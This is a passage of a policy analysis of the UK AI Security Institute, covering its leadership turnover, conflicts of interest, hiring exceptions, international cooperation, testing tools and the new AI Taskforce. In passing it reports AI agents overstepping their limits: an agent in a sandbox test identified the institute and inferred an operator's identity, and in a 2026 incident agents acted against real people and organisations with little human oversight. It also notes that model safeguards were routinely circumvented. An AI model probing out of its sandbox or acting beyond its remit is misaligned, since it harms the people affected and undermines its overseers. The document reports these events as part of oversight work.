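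Some people left much sooner. David Krueger, an academic who helped set up the taskforce, went back to his university after six months. Hogarth announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023, but by February 2024 she no longer held the post.

Turnover on this scale is tolerable among engineers but riskier among leaders. In the year or so to October 2026 the institute lost its founding director, its interim director, its chief scientist and its full-time chief technology officer. Several people from one small team left with Irving, and Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as everyone else. However, Hogarth and Summerfield stayed, and Pawan Mudigonda joined from Google DeepMind as a research director. The institute went on testing models and wrote to the prime minister in November, so it evidently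 does not depend on any one of those who left. It is too early to tell whether it can replace a whole generation of leaders with people as good.

The people who know most about frontier AI have usually worked for, or invested in, the companies that the institute tests. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the government. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The Star was reporting that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Selling dealt with the financial conflict, at great cost to him. Old friendships and the prospect of returning to industry after two years are harder to deal with. The Commission's list of AISI's recruits gives their names and job titles but not their former employers or shareholdings, so outsiders can't use it to check whether recruits have ties to the companies whose models they test.

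Conflicts can also arise inside government. Narayan, the AI minister, credited Leung with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres and other AI infrastructure, while Leung was also the institute's chief technology officer. She was therefore helping to attract AI investment while overseeing tests that might embarrass the investors. Nothing suggests that this affected any test results, and the arrangement gave the institute an unusually direct route to the prime minister. Irving's position is also delicate, because he advises an institute that funds alignment research while running an organisation that does it.

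### Fairness to other civil servants

An official might reasonably object to a colleague who earns nearly twice as much at the same grade and did not have to win an open competition. Exceptions to open competition were already controversial in 2024. That summer, a few people with links to the Labour Party got senior civil service jobs soon after the election, which led to accusations of cronyism (Brecknell, 2024, *Appointments row*). The Commission reviewed departments' use of exceptions and was largely satisfied, but found that they had not always fully justified an appointment. It recommended that they consider conflicts of interest thoroughly and plan who would take over each role.

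AISI has a good answer to part of the objection. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field where the civil service "simply struggles to recruit", so few existing officials can have missed out on a job they were able to do. AISI's recruits also get more scrutiny than most temporary appointees, because they go through technical interviews and the Commission publishes the names of most of the best-paid ones.

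Irving thought the institute had earned its freedom. He thought friction with the rest of government had fallen over time because when a team uses its freedom to get results, "people tend to give you further freedoms". The Commission's account supports him, at least on hiring, since the Commission expanded the pilot only after AISI had shown that it could keep to the conditions. This is a decent reply to officials who resent the special treatment, but it doesn't much help a new team that has no results yet. Freedom that depends on results is also easier to lose. An accident like the one in the summer of 2026, when the institute's AI agents acted against real people and organisations, could make regulators and ministers less generous.

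Exceptions are meant for short-term needs, but the government has a long-term need for people who understand AI. If the institute keeps replacing one set of two-year recruits with another, it will have used temporary permissions to build a permanent parallel hiring system. A department can instead make temporary staff permanent if the Commission approves a fair process for assessing them on merit. The first of the 15 people on the Commission's list will reach the end of their 24 months in the spring of 2027.

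## What other governments can copy

The closest thing to advice for other governments under Ilott's name is a few paragraphs of "Our First Year" about what governments should do together once they have experts. Companies may build a model in one country, but people everywhere use it, so Ilott and Leung conclude that "there's no route to safe AI from one country acting alone". The founders had "no playbook", and the essay doesn't explain how to recruit researchers or what to pay them.

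They wanted governments to agree, before any crisis, which harms worried them and which tests would count as evidence. The first step was to establish a shared account of the science through an international review, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, with contributors from 30 countries and AISI as its secretariat. The next was to set red lines. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 28 international partners agreed that, without safeguards, frontier models should not have abilities such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons or evading human oversight. Governments would then have to agree how to track models approaching those lines and how to respond.

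The red lines are still unfinished. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung said the institute was working with others on specific thresholds. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework and puts first its failure to define acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The advice is sensible, but Britain hasn't yet shown how to follow it. Burnham will get another chance in 2027, when the UK chairs the G20. According to the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham wants the group to discuss four principles, including that independent experts, possibly working inside the AI companies, should check how developers manage risk.

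### Joint tests and shared tools

Ilott and Leung's main evidence that governments can cooperate on technical work was an agreement the British and American institutes signed in April 2024. According to the AI Security Institute, the two bodies promised to test models together, share research and model access, and let experts transfer between them. Late that year they tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. TIME reported that the Claude model was better than any other the institutes had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research, and that its safeguards could be "routinely circumvented".

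The cooperation has continued since the administration that signed the deal left office and the American body was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026 the two bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British, despite the promise to share access. A government that signs a similar agreement should probably treat it as a working arrangement between agencies, which political leaders on either side can override.

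The wider network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its members met in Seoul in 2026 to work on best practice in evaluation. This work is useful, but much narrower than the "developed reflex for responding" that Ilott and Leung hoped for.

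The easiest thing to copy is Inspect, the testing software that the institute released in April 2024. It lets a tester hold a long exchange with a model, give the model tools to use, and have another model grade the results. The institute added dozens of ready-made tests that November. Ilott and Leung wrote at the time that other governments and some leading developers already used the software. The institute has since released tools for isolating AI agents during tests and for reading the records of what they did. In June 2026 it published an engineering playbook, with parts of the system it uses for its own evaluations. A small team could use all this to start testing publicly available models without negotiating with any company.

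The software doesn't make the tests safe to run, though. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described putting an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The accident in which agents acted against real people happened a few months later. Narayan told Parliament that in this incident, and in similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, the agents had worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement. A new institute that copies the cyber tests will therefore need engineers who can contain and watch the agents, and it is unlikely to have them at first.

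### Why observers call it a template

In May 2026, The Star called the institute's work a "blueprint" for other governments. It explained that many governments don't understand AI well enough to police it and rely on companies to regulate themselves, whereas the British had brought technical knowledge into their own decisions. It also reported that Olivia Shen, of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, thought the institute had become a template. Leung met government leaders in Australia in 2025, on a visit Shen helped organise, and Australia opened its own institute the following year. In May 2026 the two institutes agreed to share research findings and work together on evaluation.

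Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counted seven more national institutes since the UK's, but still called the British one "the only well-resourced institute". The count shows that other governments are copying the idea, but gives little evidence of whether their versions work. By October 2026, opinion in the UK was less favourable. Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

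The British institute's £66 million a year (about $88 million) is roughly nine times the $10 million or so that The Star reported for CAISI in 2026. Singapore's institute grew out of a Digital Trust Centre that started in 2022 with $37 million in set-up funding, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*. Although that was not an annual budget, it suggests a small, rich country can afford a serious attempt.

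The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and special permission to hire them quickly. There is little public information about the other two institutes' technical staff and hiring powers, so a comparison can't show how much the UK's special permission matters.

A government's access to AI models doesn't depend on how much it spends. The American institute signed agreements for pre-deployment access with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when its budget was about a tenth of the British one. In April 2026, the UK got access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but Singapore did not. Having the companies in your own country obviously helps. The UK is unusual because foreign companies voluntarily give it early access, and other governments will find this the hardest part of its record to repeat.

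### What the British result may have depended on

Ilott has not listed the conditions for the institute's success, so the lessons here are inferences from its history. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up and so is not a neutral judge, told CEPA that it succeeded through early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. The record mostly fits this account.

Other leaders could in principle request access personally, as Sunak did, since this takes only their time. But Britain asked first, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will not visit every capital. The early funding also mattered, because it let the taskforce start hiring straight away.

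Hiring rules are probably the easiest part to copy. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, told GovInsider that well-meant practices such as name-blind recruitment and standardised interview panels can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills, and that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff. Many civil services have similar rules. Changing them for one small team would cost very little, although officials elsewhere may object.

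Other governments would find the institute's London location harder to copy. The city has one of the best AI workforces outside the United States, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, so the institute can recruit locally. But the institute also has an office in San Francisco, which suggests that London's workforce was not enough.

The UK also belongs to Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Bradley said this underpinned a "very robust" partnership with the American government. The 17-day interruption in September suggests the partnership is less robust than that, at least when the White House has other priorities. The alliance may have helped end the interruption quickly, but there is no public evidence either way.

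A determined government could arrange the sponsorship, the money and the hiring rules within a year or so, but it could not create an AI industry or an intelligence alliance in that time.

### Scarce experts and duplicate institutes

Most countries are much smaller than the UK and have few people who can evaluate frontier AI. If each of them founds an institute, they will compete for the same researchers and may duplicate each other's tests. CEPA also warns of conflicting standards. Japan leads a G7 project on AI safety, the EU hopes its AI Act will become a global benchmark, the United States has run classified tests since June 2026, and a UN scientific panel has published its own principles. Companies could face many overlapping tests.

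Pooling work helps with part of this. The international science review spares 30 governments from each writing their own. The institute funds alignment research through the Alignment Project, which had raised £27 million with its partners by February 2026 and was supporting 60 projects. Staff transfers, like those in the 2024 agreement with the Americans, let two institutes use the same expert. Hogarth told TIME that safety work is "a global public good", meaning that everyone benefits whoever pays for it. That is a reason to share the work, but it also gives each government an excuse to let others pay.

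Institutes can also specialise. The Centre for Future Generations lists the French institute's tasks as developing new evaluations, providing the infrastructure to run them and holding a recurring evaluation campaign. For Singapore's institute, the list includes finding ways to show where and how AI content was generated. Singapore has also become a meeting place for researchers from rival powers. The steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song from Berkeley, Xue Lan from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Andrew Yao from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. A close American ally might find it harder to bring such a group together.

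No single institute could cover every risk. CEPA points out that specialist organisations outside government have grown up for this reason, such as METR, which tests whether AI systems can copy themselves, and Apollo Research, which tests them for deception. Bradley doubted that any one evaluator could set standards for the whole world. Institutes can divide up the work only if they trust each other's tests, so Ilott and Leung's advice to agree on valid methods in advance applies here too.

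A country that relies on pooling depends on whoever runs the laboratory, and the British institute keeps some of its results private. A small state would therefore still need enough technical staff of its own to question another institute's results and explain them to ministers. Employing them should cost far less than £66 million a year. The state could also train its existing officials, as Wallich and a colleague at the institute did with a course that has reached more than 400 British civil servants.

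### The AI Taskforce as a second attempt

The British government is now copying its own model with the AI Taskforce that Ilott leads. Like the taskforce of 2023, it follows the example of the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce. According to *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the vaccine unit showed that "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can get extraordinary results.

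The new unit's main job, however, is to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy. It also leads public sector adoption of AI and is supposed to help the economy grow. The institute still does the safety testing, and Leung, who has a role in both, connects the two.

Accountability is less clear than the announcement suggests. Vallance answers to the prime minister, but the unit answers to Narayan and the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, and is based with Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state.

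The vaccine comparison is also weaker for adoption than it was for testing. The institute could make progress by putting good researchers in one building and getting them access to models, whereas Ilott's new unit has to change how departments with their own staff, budgets and computer systems work. The same reorganisation moved the Government Digital Service, which tries to align digital strategy across departments, to the culture department. Angela Hilton, a former product lead at the service, complained that its staff had belonged to three departments in three years and that each move takes time and money, The Stack reported. Ilott will presumably need the service's help, but its staff now work for a different minister.

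Having one central office both promote and test AI is a gamble. The institute's warnings can quickly reach the people planning to use AI in public services, but those people also have a reason to find the warnings inconvenient. A government copying the arrangement might prefer to put more distance between its testers and the people promoting AI.

There is very little evidence yet of how the Taskforce is doing, as Ilott took over only in August. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the witnesses for a hearing on 13 October. The government sent de Zoete and two other senior officials, but not Ilott. The July announcement set no targets for adoption, so it will be hard to judge later whether the unit has worked.
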